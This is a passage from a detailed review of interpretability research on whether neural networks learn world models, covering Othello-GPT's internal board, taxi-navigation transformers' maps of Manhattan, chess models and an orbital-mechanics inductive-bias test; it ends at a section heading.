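A network should get credit for a world model only if a simple formula could not have computed that model from the network's input. Simple formulas can do this more often than one might expect. Li and colleagues give an example based on a theorem that Floris Takens published in 1980. Suppose that a system's state takes n numbers to describe and changes according to a fixed, smooth rule, and that someone records only one number at each step. Under mild conditions, 2n + 1 consecutive readings are enough to reconstruct the full state, up to a smooth distortion.

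A swinging pendulum's state consists of its angle and speed, which five successive readings of the angle are enough to determine. Suppose researchers train a network to predict the next angle from such readings, and a linear probe then finds the speed in its activations. The data contained only angles, but the difference between two successive angles gives the approximate speed. That difference is a weighted sum, so a linear probe could compute it from the readings alone, without the network.

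In Othello, part of the board is in the data in this sense. A square outside the centre is empty unless its name appears in the list of moves, so a weighted sum of the moves can identify every empty square. As long as the players alternate, it can also identify who placed each disc from whether the move number was odd or even. But it can't account for flips, because whether a move flips a disc depends on a combination of earlier moves. The network therefore probably learns who owns each disc now. The direct test would fit a linear formula to the list of moves itself. When the input and the activations differ greatly in size, Li and colleagues suggest comparing the network with a random one instead, and Othello-GPT passes that test.

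The geographic map is a harder case, since counts of which words appear together already contain a rough map. Li and colleagues write that more work would be needed to show that the map is learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* has since tested this on Pythia-160m, a much smaller language model than Llama-2, using Gurnee and Tegmark's world dataset. Linear probes on the average of each name's token embeddings, before any layer had processed them, reached an R² of about 0.45. Such a probe gives each token a fixed score and averages the scores, so this part of the map needs no computation by the layers. Presumably, the probes work because pieces of names such as "ville" and "grad" are more common in some regions than in others.

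When random layers replaced the trained ones, R² fell to about 0.38 by the last layer. The trained layers did slightly better at first and clearly better by the end of the network. So Pythia's layers add something to the map, but much of it was there from the start.

Llama-2's map is much more accurate, and it improves through the first half of the layers, which suggests that those layers contribute more. But Gurnee and Tegmark probed only the last token of each name, so some of the improvement may come from the early layers gathering information from the other tokens. The improvement therefore doesn't show how much of the map is learned.

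### Did the task require it?

If researchers train a network to label reviews as positive or negative, it is no surprise to find sentiment in its activations. Li and colleagues call a world model emergent only if no simple formula can read it from the output. (Other researchers use "emergent" for abilities that appear suddenly during training, which is a different idea.)

Othello-GPT outputs a score for each possible move. These scores show which moves are legal, but many different boards allow the same legal moves, so the scores shouldn't be enough to reconstruct the whole board. Othello-GPT therefore probably meets the criterion, although training a probe on the scores would be a useful check.

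The criterion is difficult to apply to a large language model. Llama-2 scores 32,000 tokens but has at most 8,192 activations per layer. Since each score is a weighted sum of the final activations, a linear formula using all the scores could recover almost anything that a linear probe can read at the last layer. Researchers would have to restrict the formula to, for example, the scores of a few tokens. Even then, a high score for "France" after the name of a town would indicate roughly where the town is.

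### Does the model affect the output?

A world model is causal if it determines some aspect of what the network does. Li and colleagues' example is a network that Radford and others trained in 2017 to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked whether the review was positive. The network wrote positive text when the researchers fixed this neuron at one value and negative text when they fixed it at another. The neuron therefore determines the tone of the text, though not which character comes next.

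Othello-GPT meets this criterion, because changing a disc in its internal board changes the predicted moves to match. Li and colleagues explain that they had to edit several layers because they changed only the activations for the latest move, so later layers could still get information about the old board from the activations for earlier moves.

The best evidence for the map comes from other models. *More than Correlation* edited DeBERTa's activations for city names so that a probe would place the cities closer to their true locations. This made a classifier that used the model's last layer better at naming each city's country, while edits that made the locations less accurate made the classifier worse. The researchers supplied the true locations, so some improvement is expected if later layers use any information related to them. The neuron edits in Llama-2 itself gave only weak evidence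 for places.

A network may use a fact even when an edit has no effect. If researchers delete the direction a probe found, the network may still have the same information along other directions. *Refit the Probe* (2026) therefore recommends fitting a new probe to the edited activations to check that the fact is gone. In the models it studied, the facts turned out to matter once researchers removed every direction a linear probe could read. A network may also have two independent routes to the same answer, so that cutting either one alone changes nothing.

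A causally complete world model determines the whole output. This is possible in principle for random games of Othello, because the legal moves depend only on which discs belong to the current player and which to the opponent. Othello-GPT comes close, but Li and colleagues cite evidence that it also relies on brittle heuristics, so its predictions don't depend on the board alone. No map could determine everything Llama-2 writes, and Li and colleagues doubt that anyone will find a complete world model in ChatGPT.

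Some researchers speculate that a general-purpose system can have at most a local world model, which works only for certain inputs. This limit hardly matters for Othello-GPT, because its only inputs are Othello games. Llama-2's map of places may well be local, since adding a few random tokens before a place's name made the map less accurate.

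## Is the board computed by a general rule or by many local ones?

Othello-GPT's internal board is accurate, and editing it changes the moves that the network predicts, but neither finding explains how the network gets from a list of moves to a board. It could follow a short procedure based on the rules of Othello. This procedure starts with the four central discs. After each move, it checks all eight directions from the new disc and flips every line of the opponent's discs that the new disc encloses. A few lines of code can do this on a board of any size. The network might instead rely on a very large number of local rules, each covering a few particular squares. The two methods could give the same results in almost every game and still behave very differently if the game changed.

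### Why the network can't replay the game

Othello-GPT has only eight layers, so it can't update the board one move at a time through a whole game. It processes every move in the list, but each layer can use only what earlier layers computed for the previous moves. Suppose layer 5 completes the board after move 29, counting the first layer as 0. Layer 6 can then add move 30 and layer 7 can add move 31, but no layers are left to add move 32.

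Wong (2025), in *othello gpt 1*, found the same limit in a smaller network trained on 6×6 Othello. Updating the board one move at a time would have taken 31 layers, but the network seemed to need only about five. Probes could read the previous board and the discs just captured, which a move-by-move update would use. Wong still concluded that the network must compute the boards for many moves in parallel, perhaps by refining rough estimates layer by layer.

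### The bag of heuristics

In 2024, student researchers in a training programme created by Nanda tried to trace this calculation in Othello-GPT itself. They reported that the network had learned "a bag of heuristics", meaning many independent rules about small parts of the board instead of one short algorithm.

They best explained how the network identifies empty squares, which only requires checking whether anyone has played there. *How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank*, a technical note from the project, describes one first-layer neuron for each of the 60 playable squares, active only when someone has just played on that square. Attention heads bring in the earlier moves. One head covers the move before the latest, another covers the move before that, and several others seem to cover the rest. Nanda and colleagues had found the same step with probes, which distinguished empty squares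 from filled ones with 76.8% accuracy before the first layer's attention heads and 98.9% just after them.

Working out who owns each disc is harder. Suppose the opponent has just played A4, and there are discs on B4 and C4. One neuron in the second layer then pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours", the label for the opponent's discs. This is reasonable, because the new disc must have trapped something. If it trapped the discs on B4 and C4, the disc at the other end, on D4, must be the opponent's too. But the neuron responds only to whether B4 and C4 are filled, not to whose discs are there. If A4 trapped discs along a diagonal instead, B4 may still belong to the current player. When the neuron was wrong in this way, the network still reached the right labels, but in later layers.

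*Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) traces a more precise local rule. In its example, attention heads supply the owners of the discs in a line, and an early MLP combines this information like a logical AND. If White's move makes the line white, black, white, the middle disc flips.

The students also followed the probe's reading of each square from layer to layer. It often rose and fell before settling, as expected if the network were adding up many fallible rules. This is weaker evidence than the traced neurons, because the students used a probe fitted at layer 6 for every layer, and that mismatch may have caused some of the movement. They called their report interim and their account of ownership a conjecture, and said they couldn't rule out that the network had also learned a succinct algorithm.

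### From the board to the legal moves

The evidence for local rules is much more systematic in the second half of the task, where the network turns its board into a list of legal moves. Wong found a neuron that responds when F2 is empty, F3 is "yours" and F4 is "mine", and then raises the score for F2. Playing F2 is legal in that position because the new disc would trap the one on F3.

There are 1,036 patterns that make a move legal, counting every starting square, direction and length of line. The students found neurons in layers 4 to 6 that detected 75.2% of them almost perfectly, with an F1 score above 0.99. Lowering the threshold to 0.9 raised the share to 90.6%. The maximum possible is 92.7%, because 76 of the patterns start on the four central squares, which are never empty.

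"Heuristic" is a misleading word for these neurons because their rule, though local, is exact, unlike the one for A4. F2 is always a legal move when it is empty, F3 is the opponent's and F4 is one's own.

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025), which has two authors from the 2024 group, automated the search for such neurons. It fitted each neuron with a decision tree, which predicts the neuron's activity from a branching series of yes-or-no questions about the position, such as whether the disc on D1 is "yours". With at most four questions in a row, the trees reached an R² above 0.7 for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5, or about 45%.

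Singh and colleagues took the neurons that the trees described well and replaced them with the trees' predictions. The network still predicted legal moves accurately. When they removed those neurons instead, its performance dropped sharply. The trees therefore capture most of what these neurons contribute.

Singh and colleagues also ran a more targeted test, with less clear results. For each square, they chose one line of three squares that can make it a legal move and switched off the neurons whose trees matched that line. They then compared positions where this line made the move legal with positions where a different line did. The effect was weaker for squares next to the centre. For the other squares, the move's probability fell by an average of 6.2 percentage points in the first group and 3.1 in the second. It fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of the first group and 0.76% of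 the second. That is a tenfold difference, but such large drops were rare even in the first group. In about two thirds of that group, the move kept more than a tenth of its probability, so the network must have other ways of recognizing it as legal.

The rule-like neurons are mostly in layers 5 and 6, after the network has built most of its board. The earlier layers seem to spread the computation across many neurons, and short decision trees describe those neurons less well. So the best evidence for local rules is about how Othello-GPT uses its board. Only a few traced examples support the claim that it also builds the board with local rules.

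### Legal moves before the board

If the network always computed the board before the legal moves, the complete board should appear in an earlier layer than the moves. Nanda and colleagues tested this by applying their board probes and the network's unembedding at every layer. For each position, they recorded the first layer at which all 64 squares were correct and the first layer at which all the legal moves were correct.

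From about move 30, the legal moves sometimes came before the full board, and increasingly often as the game went on. This may be because the network doesn't need the whole board to find them. But the moves still often came first when the test required only 90% of the squares to be correct, and when it required only the squares that make each legal move playable.

Late in the game, few squares are empty, and each is more likely to be a legal move. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network may use shortcuts at this stage, such as whether an empty square is on the edge or has the player's own discs around it. Their probes also became less accurate towards the end of the game. They couldn't tell whether the network computes the board less accurately because it has shortcuts, or learned the shortcuts because the board is hard for it to compute.

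However, the network still uses its board at this stage. When Nanda and colleagues repeated their editing test on 1,000 positions after move 30, the average number of errors fell from 1.988 without the edit to 0.112 with it. The early layers may produce a quick prediction that later layers check against the board, or separate mechanisms may contribute to the same prediction. Either way, the edit's near-perfect success doesn't prove that every correct prediction comes from the board.

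Othello-GPT also becomes less reliable as the game goes on. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) found that the total probability it gives to illegal moves rises, reaching 7.1% at move 58. This could be because its internal board becomes less accurate or because its shortcuts are imperfect, but the measurement can't distinguish between the two.

### An orrery or a pile of epicycles

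Mitchell was unimpressed by the nonlinear probes in the first Othello study, but changed her mind after Nanda's linear result, which she and some collaborators tried and failed to disprove. The students' report raised a new doubt. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* (2025), Mitchell accepts that the network uses its board, but asks whether its representation of the game is also abstract and easy to use for answering questions.

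Mitchell writes that if the students are right, Othello-GPT has something more like Ptolemy's epicycles than an orrery, in which one can see how the parts fit together. In Ptolemy's astronomy, each planet moves around a small circle, the epicycle, whose centre travels around a larger one. With enough adjustments, such a system can predict where the planets will appear without being a simple account of how they move. Mitchell's test is whether the model could adapt to a new situation, such as Othello on a 10×10 board. She thinks a bag of heuristics could not easily do so, because its rules are about particular squares on the original board.

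Testing Othello-GPT directly on a larger board would be unfair because it has tokens for only 60 squares, so it can't process a move on the outer rows, however it computes the smaller board. A fairer test would add tokens for the new squares, train the network briefly on larger boards, and measure how much less training it needs than an untrained network. A network with a general rule should need far less, since it would have to learn only where the new squares are.

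In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) changed the rules instead of the board size. They trained networks like Othello-GPT on mixtures of ordinary Othello and a variant. In one variant, only the outermost two discs of a captured line flip. In another, captured discs disappear, and a player may move next to any of their own discs. Using probes fitted on one game, they could edit the network's representation of the board in the other game almost as well as with that game's own probes.

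In a third mixture, the two games had the same rules, but one used scrambled names for the squares. The directions for the two boards looked unrelated at first, but after a rotation their average cosine similarity was 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions aligned in the same way. The network had therefore learned a representation of the board that did not depend on the names of the squares. But it had trained on 20 million games of each kind, all on 8×8 boards, so the shared representation does not show that it could adapt to a new game.

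Othello-GPT's representation of the board also has more structure than separate probes for each square would show. The usual linear probes use 192 directions, one for each combination of a square and a label. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) replaces these with a probe that has one vector for each square and one for each label, and combines them to read the board. This probe reached 99% accuracy with just over half as many parameters. About 60% of the nearest neighbours among its square vectors were also neighbours on the board, a much higher share than in the same kind of probe fitted to random codes for the same positions.

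This geometry would be unnecessary if the network only stored 64 unrelated facts. However, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg didn't study how the network computes the board, and a collection of local rules could still produce a well-organized representation.

### What a general rule looks like in eight layers

A network that has to apply a general rule in parallel may also implement it as many local rules. Addition can be done this way. The method taught at school works from right to left, carrying along the way, so longer numbers take more steps, but a computer chip can find all the carries at once by checking many conditions. In binary, there is a carry into the third column from the right if both digits in the second column are 1, or if both digits in the first column are 1 and at least one digit in the second is 1. Each column has its own list of conditions, which gets longer towards the left.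 The conditions are always right and a short recipe generates all of them, but someone who examined them one by one could easily mistake them for a bag of heuristics.

The neurons for empty squares and many of the neurons for legal moves are like these conditions, but the A4 neuron isn't, because it is sometimes wrong. Even when local rules are exact, the network has to learn each one from examples, because nothing in Othello-GPT's design makes the rule for one square carry over to the next. Mitchell is therefore probably right that it would adapt poorly to a larger board. That weakness would come as much from the network's design as from what it learned. Many local rules may be close to the best solution available to a network with eight layers.

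The ownership of discs may also depend less on local rules than the students thought. Maar's *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* (2025) identified global "flip" circuits, which carry changes of ownership from one move to later ones. Singh and colleagues acknowledge this finding, and their trees can't describe these circuits. Maar also found mild evidence against treating individual neurons as clean rules. It is still unclear how much of the board is computed by these circuits and how much by neurons like the one for A4.

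## Can a model hold an accurate map and still navigate badly?

Tracing neurons, as researchers did in Othello-GPT, is slow and requires access to a network's activations. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, judged world models mainly by the networks' output. Their main test case was the street map of Manhattan, and they concluded that their models were very far from recovering it. Two years later, another group examined the activations of one of the same models and found an accurate map.

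### The taxi data

Vafa and colleagues used records of New York taxi rides from early 2014, which show where each ride started and ended but not the route. They matched these points to a graph of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, then generated routes between them. Each route is a list of tokens: the origin, the destination, a compass direction for every move (such as N or SW), and an end marker. The tokens for intersections are only labels, so a model has to learn from the routes which intersections are connected.

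They built three training sets. The first contains 2.9 million shortest paths. The second contains 31 million "noisy" shortest paths, computed after randomly lengthening the streets to mimic traffic. The third contains 91 million random walks, which take a random legal turn at each intersection and whose stopping points serve as the destinations. They trained GPT-2-style transformers from scratch on each set and kept the better of two sizes, which was 89 million parameters for the shortest paths and 1.5 billion for the other two sets.

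All three models did very well on the usual tests. Their most likely next turn was legal more than 99% of the time. They produced valid complete routes 96% to 99% of the time for pairs of places they had not seen in training, and the shortest-path model found the true shortest path 97% of the time. Linear probes also identified the current intersection with at least 91% accuracy.

### Two routes to one corner

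A program can make legal moves almost all the time without tracking the board. Vafa and colleagues imagine a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are hardly ever full. They therefore designed two tests based on longer sequences.

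Suppose two taxis with the same destination leave the same corner and reach corner C by different routes, one driving north then east and the other east then north. From there, the same routes are legal for both. The compression test checks whether the model treats them alike. It samples 30 continuations from the model after the first route, then looks up the probability the model assigns to each move in those continuations after the second route. The pair fails if any move's probability is below 1%. The compression score is the share of pairs that pass.

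Now suppose that the second taxi is at a different corner, D. A driver can go north for three blocks from C but only two from D. "North" is legal at both corners, and so is "north, north", so a test of the next turn can't tell them apart. Only "north, north, north" can. The distinction test uses the shortest sequences that are legal from C but not from D:

recall = (true distinguishing sequences that the model accepts from C and rejects from D) / (all true distinguishing sequences)

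precision = (the model's distinguishing sequences that are legal from C but not from D) / (all the model's distinguishing sequences)

The scores separate the three models much more clearly than the usual tests do:

| Trained on | Probe accuracy | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
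| Random walks | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

A perfect model would score 1 on all of them, but the compression test is very strict. If each continuation has 40 moves, a pair has to pass 1,200 checks. A model with an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of failing each check would pass only about 30% of pairs.

The scores also depend on the 1% threshold. At 0.01%, the random-walk model scored 0.79 on compression, 1.00 on precision and 0.97 on recall. No threshold that Vafa and colleagues tried gave perfect scores, but judged by these, the model's map does not seem very far from the true one.

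### Detours and impossible streets

In another test, Vafa and colleagues sometimes replaced a model's chosen turn with a different legal one, always leaving enough moves to reach the destination. When each turn had a 1% chance of being replaced, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69% for the shortest-path model and from 96% to 52% for the noisy model. When the chance was 10%, both shares fell below 10%.

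The random-walk model was much more robust to detours. It completed 97% of routes when half its turns were random detours and 74% when three quarters were. Its success rate fell to 51% when three quarters of its turns were detours chosen as the legal turns to which it assigned the lowest probability. MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* reported that detours "caused all the navigation models to fail", which is true of this model only in the harshest conditions.

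Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by each model's routes. They sampled 6,400 routes and traced each on the real map. Whenever a move was illegal, their algorithm added a street, choosing the endpoint that let the rest of the route continue longest. The random-walk model's map had streets labelled northwest that ran east, and others that would have to pass over other streets.

The control used correct routes with some directions changed to match the model's error rate. The map built from these routes was much closer to the real one, so the control rules out the possibility that the model had the right map and occasionally wrote down a wrong direction at random. But it doesn't rule out a model that has the right map and is wrong about where the taxi is. Such a model would continue legally from the wrong intersection. The algorithm would then have to draw a street from the taxi's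 real location to somewhere on the imagined route, and that street would look like a flyover.

### Random games and championship games

Vafa and colleagues ran the same tests on both versions of Othello-GPT from the original study. The version trained on random games scored 0.98 on compression, 0.99 on precision and 1.00 on recall, while the version trained on championship games scored 0.00, 0.65 and 0.27. With a 10% chance of a random detour at each move, the random-games version still played 97% of games legally, and the championship version only 5%.

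Vafa's explanation, in MIT's account, is that random players show the full set of possible moves, including bad ones that champions would avoid. But the model trained on random games also had far more data. A model of championship play should give legal but bad moves a low probability, so its output can be a poor guide to whether it represents the rules.

The compression test also assumes that what comes next depends only on the current state. This is true in random games. In human games, earlier moves also reveal the players' skill, and Karvonen's chess networks used that information. In the noisy taxi data, the route so far gives clues about which streets are slow. An ideal predictor with a perfect map could therefore predict different continuations after two routes to the same corner.

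Vafa and colleagues also tried a version of the tests on general-purpose language models, using puzzles about who sits in which of three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the clues fixed the whole arrangement. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often judged a further clue differently depending on which set it had been given, and it scored only 0.21 on compression.

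### The map in the activations

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the activations of the taxi model trained on random walks, one of the models they call TaxiGPT. For each intersection, they averaged the activations from many visits and subtracted the overall average to get one direction per intersection. They read the taxi's position by finding the intersection whose average was closest to the current activation. At layer 18, this method was at least 90% accurate for 99.6% of intersections on new rides.

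To test whether the model uses this position, they picked two intersections that were each one move from the destination but required different moves to reach it. With the taxi at the first intersection, they subtracted that intersection's direction from the activation at layer 11 and added the second intersection's direction. If the model used the edited position, it should choose the move that leads to the destination from the second intersection. It did so in 93% of 200 sampled cases, compared with 0% without the edit and 8% when the edit used random intersections. Over a much larger set of cases, the edit worked more than half the time for 94% of intersections.

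The model also represents how the streets connect. Beckmann and colleagues fitted a linear probe for each of the eight compass directions to predict which intersection a move that way would lead to. At intersections left out of the fitting, the probes were right for 89.2% of legal moves, including moves the taxi did not make. In a second test, they added the activation direction for one intersection to the model's activations, gave the model a move, and checked which intersection's activation direction grew most. For 76.6% of streets, it was that of the correct next intersection. TaxiGPT therefore partly meets the stricter definition of a world model, which requires predicting what happens next.

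A separate feature, which Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass, encodes the direction of the destination. It is a circle in the activations, like the circles for days of the week, and its angle gives the destination's bearing with a median error of 18 degrees. When they set the compass to a different bearing, the taxi drove that way. When they removed it, the taxi reached only 23% of destinations 18 to 32 moves away, down from 94%, although more than 99% of its moves were still legal.

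### From a weak signal to an illegal turn

Beckmann and colleagues repeated the test that produced the reconstructed map, in which the model navigates between randomly chosen places. It reached the destination on 81% of rides and made an illegal move on 8.5%. These rides are unusual for the model because the origin and destination are typically 32 moves apart, compared with 9 in training, where random walks tend to stay near their starting point.

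The explanation starts with how the model stores positions, using one direction for each of about 4,500 intersections. Most of the variation among these directions fits into 244 dimensions, so the directions overlap, which is called superposition. The average angle between an intersection's direction and its nearest neighbour's is 48 degrees. The cosine of that angle is about 0.67, so a signal for one intersection also partly activates another.

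Suppose the signal for the taxi's true intersection has a strength of 500. The signal for its neighbour is 0.67 × 500 = 335, which is 165 lower. If the true signal weakens to 240, the neighbour's falls to 161 and the gap is only 79. Random activity in the same dimensions can then more easily push the neighbour's signal above the true one, and the signals for thousands of other intersections could also exceed it.

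The true signal weakens sharply when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and still has at least 20 to go. Such positions make up 0.1% of positions in ordinary rides and 5.4% in the test, but they account for 57% of the rides that end in an illegal move. The noise also grows as a ride gets longer.

Many mistakes about position do no harm, because the model encodes intersections with the same legal moves in similar directions, which Beckmann and colleagues call affordance packing. If the model confuses two such intersections, its next move will still be legal. It can then recover using the positions it encoded at earlier moves. When they erased those earlier positions on rides of around 30 moves, the accuracy of reading the current position fell from 99.8% to 14.8%.

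In 25% of the errors that cause illegal moves, the position signal is weak enough that a partly similar intersection has the strongest signal, and some of its legal moves are illegal at the true intersection. In another 24%, the true intersection is still the strongest, but the weaker activity of others is enough to favour an illegal move. In 29%, the signal is so weak that the strongest intersection is almost unrelated to the true one. A further 16% involve both a noisy position signal and a feature that normally makes the model stop early. In most of the rest, the model happened to sample a move that it had given a very low probability.

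To test whether weak signals and noise cause the errors, Beckmann and colleagues introduced both into rides that were going well, and the model began to choose illegal moves. In rides that were about to fail, removing the noise reduced the probability of an illegal move by 63% to 90%, depending on the type of error. Random edits of the same size had much less effect.

They give a similar explanation for the detour and compression results. A single forced turn doesn't disturb the position signal any more than a freely chosen one, but repeated detours keep the taxi far from its destination late in the ride, where the signal is weakest. In the compression test, they examined 146 pairs of routes, 94 of which failed, and could read the correct shared intersection after both routes in every pair. When they kept the routes the same and moved the destination from at most 4 moves away to at least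 61, the compression score fell from 0.98 to 0.17. A low score for this model therefore mostly reflects difficulty with the long drive remaining, rather than a failure to recognize that two routes have reached the same intersection.

### How much of the verdict survives?

Beckmann and colleagues tested this explanation most directly by adding the true intersection's direction at layer 11 after every move, to reinforce the correct position. The share of rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, which means the edit prevented about two thirds of the failures. Success on adversarial detours rose from 63.1% to 71.9%, and compression rose from 0.52 to 0.69.

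The last two gains are much smaller as a share of the possible improvement, since the edit removed only about a quarter of the detour failures and a third of the compression failures. A stronger edit, or one at several layers, might do more, and some detour rides fail because the model stops in the wrong place. Even so, the evidence that position errors cause the failures is strongest for illegal moves on long rides.

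For the random-walk model, Vafa and colleagues were wrong to infer an incoherent map from incoherent routes. But they defined recovery of a world model in terms of output, and by that definition the model still falls short. The edit also supplies the true position, which the model doesn't have when it generates routes by itself. A traveller with an excellent map will still get lost if they keep misjudging which corner they are on. If we want a world model because it should work in unfamiliar conditions, the failures on long rides and detours matter whatever their cause.

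### Shortest paths make a worse map

The original verdict fares better for the other two models. Beckmann and colleagues ran the same measurements on all three:

| Trained on | Intersections decoded with at least 90% accuracy | Intersections where position edits usually work | Intersections whose full set of legal moves is readable | Rides without an illegal move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 12.7% | 14.9% | 18.1% | 71.7% |
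| Noisy shortest paths | 17.1% | 16.9% | 22.3% | 74.7% |
| Random walks | 99.6% | 94.0% | 99.4% | 91.5% |

The low figures in the first column seem to contradict Vafa and colleagues, whose probes read the position correctly more than 90% of the time in these models too. Much of the difference comes from the method. In a separate experiment on the shortest-path model, a trained linear probe was right 92.3% of the time, while comparison with averages was right only 53.9% of the time. But when Beckmann and colleagues used each method's directions to edit the position, the edits worked in 20.5% of cases with the probe and 35.5% with the averages. The model therefore contains more information about the taxi's position than the table suggests, but neither set of directions gives much control over its moves.

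Both shortest-path models do track the direction of the destination. On a shortest path, that direction is a good guide to the next turn, so the model has less need for an exact location. It is a much poorer guide on a random walk, where the model has to compute which moves are legal at the current intersection.

The amount of data doesn't explain the difference, since the noisy-path model trained on about 8.4 billion tokens and the random-walk model on about 4.7 billion, counting repeated passes. Changing the training objective hasn't solved the problem either. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) trained models on the shortest paths for 30 passes, using several objectives that reward predicting further ahead. Linear probes read the position with 93% to 97% accuracy, but compression stayed between 0.11 and 0.14, and a 1% chance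 of a detour at each turn still reduced success to around 70%.

Longer training on random walks seems to help more. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained smaller models on the random walks for six passes instead of one. One model learned only to predict the next token, and another also learned to predict its own next activations. When Beckmann and colleagues tested them, 96.7% of the first model's rides and 97.3% of the second's had no illegal move, and both models mistook the taxi's position less often than the original did. Their maps were about as accurate as the original's, so the improvement seems to come mainly from keeping better track of position. Their compression scores, 0.52 and 0.56, were hardly better than the original's.

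*Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues, 2025) found a similar contrast on four-by-four grids whose squares had new names in every sequence. In a model trained on random walks, linear probes recovered the coordinates with an R² of about 0.93. From the eighth layer on, the model no longer needed the earlier direction words to complete a loop. Models trained to find shortest paths relied on those words throughout. One of them solved every puzzle of the kind it had trained on but only 3.6% of straight paths across a five-by-five grid. The two kinds of model also had different tasks, so the random walks may not explain the whole difference.

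Random training data isn't always better, however. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 chess models and had an opponent steer each one towards positions where it would make an illegal move. The opponent succeeded in 97% of games against a model trained on 10 million random games, but in about 39% against one trained on 16 million human games. When the games began with 60 random moves, success against the second model rose to 86%. The second model had seemed safer partly because its games stayed in familiar positions, but it still failed less often than the model trained on random games.

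### What each method can miss

Tests of output need no access to activations, and a single illegal move proves that a model doesn't always follow the rules. In the chess study, the models trained on the largest datasets made legal moves more than 99.7% of the time in ordinary games, but the opponent still found failures in all of them. These tests can't show whether an error comes from a bad map, a mistaken position or a poor choice of route. They can also give a bad model a good score. Early in the training of one taxi model, Beckmann and colleagues measured a compression score of 0.40 when only 1.8% of its rides had no illegal moves. The model could pass by giving the same wrong continuations after two routes to the same place.

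Tests of activations can separate these causes, but only if researchers already know the true state and look for it in the right form. The shortest-path model shows how much the reading method can matter. A probe may also read information that the model doesn't use. Balogh and Jelasity chose moves to confuse the board probes of chess models. When the models with the most training data then made illegal moves, most of those moves were illegal even on the board that the probe read. They conclude that the board representation has little causal role in most of their models.

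That conclusion seems to conflict with Karvonen's edits, which changed a chess model's moves to fit the altered board. The choice of layer may explain the conflict. Balogh and Jelasity's probes read the last layer, where the model may no longer use the board, as seems to happen in Othello networks.

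## Do models apply a learned world state to new tasks?

Most of the tests so far measure how well a network does what it was trained to do, such as choosing a legal move or finishing a route. A general reasoner should also be able to use what it knows to answer new questions. For example, someone who can follow a game of Othello can also say who has more discs, even if nobody has asked them before. If a network has to learn such answers from scratch, its internal board is of little use beyond predicting moves, even if a probe can read the board accurately.

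*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) gives trained networks new tasks and looks at what they learn. The earlier taxi study by Vafa and colleagues had warned that a model with an incoherent map could fail at related but slightly different tasks. The new paper compares going from accurate prediction to success on new tasks with the step from Kepler to Newton. Kepler's ellipses predicted the positions of the planets almost perfectly but were little help with other problems, while Newton's laws explained the ellipses and applied to much else besides.

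### The inductive-bias test

Any set of examples fits many different rules, so anything that learns from examples has to favour some rules over others. Researchers call this tendency its inductive bias. A network that has learned a world model should favour rules that depend on the world state. For a board game, the test works like this:

1. Give every board position a random label, 0 or 1. Two lists of moves that lead to the same position get the same label.
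2. Take a copy of the trained network and fine-tune it, which means training it a little further, on 100 labelled lists.
3. Repeat this with new random labels until there are 100 fine-tuned copies.
4. Have every copy label the same new lists, and compare its labels for pairs of lists.

A position that isn't among the examples has no correct label, so the test measures consistency instead of accuracy. It produces two scores:

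respect = how often a copy gives two lists the same label when they lead to the same position

distinguishing = 1 − how often a copy gives two lists the same label when they lead to different positions

Because two different positions should share a random label about half the time, Vafa and colleagues rescale the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. Both scores are necessary, since a network that labelled every position 0 would have a perfect respect score but would not distinguish between different positions.

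### Orbits and forces

Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each and recorded the planets' positions at regular intervals as lists of tokens. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on these lists to predict each planet's next position. Its R² on new solar systems was above 0.9999.

In Newtonian mechanics, a planet's next position depends on its current state, which consists of the masses involved and the planet's position and velocity relative to the star. Vafa and colleagues used weighted sums of these quantities as labels and compared the fine-tuned copies with a simple model that had direct access to the state. The copies often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones.

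They also tested the network on Newton's law of gravitation:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here F is the force between a planet and its star, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. They fine-tuned the network to predict the forces on the planets in our solar system, supplying the true force at 1% of the points, and its predictions were poor. They also fine-tuned it to predict the force's strength in about 9,000 simulated systems, then had a program search for a short formula that matched the network's predictions for other systems. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples of predictions, and none was Newton's law. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)) and another was F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). When a simple method with access to the true state made the predictions instead, the search found Newton's law every time.

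The formulas are weak evidence for Vafa and colleagues' claim that the network extrapolates as if it constructs a different law for each sample, because all the samples came from one fine-tuned network. The formula with two cosines ignores distance, and its value can't vary by even a factor of two, so the search probably found almost no pattern. The network still clearly failed, and a shortage of examples doesn't easily explain the failure, because the fine-tuning data included two points from every test system in addition to the 9,000 systems.

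### Othello scores and Othello tasks

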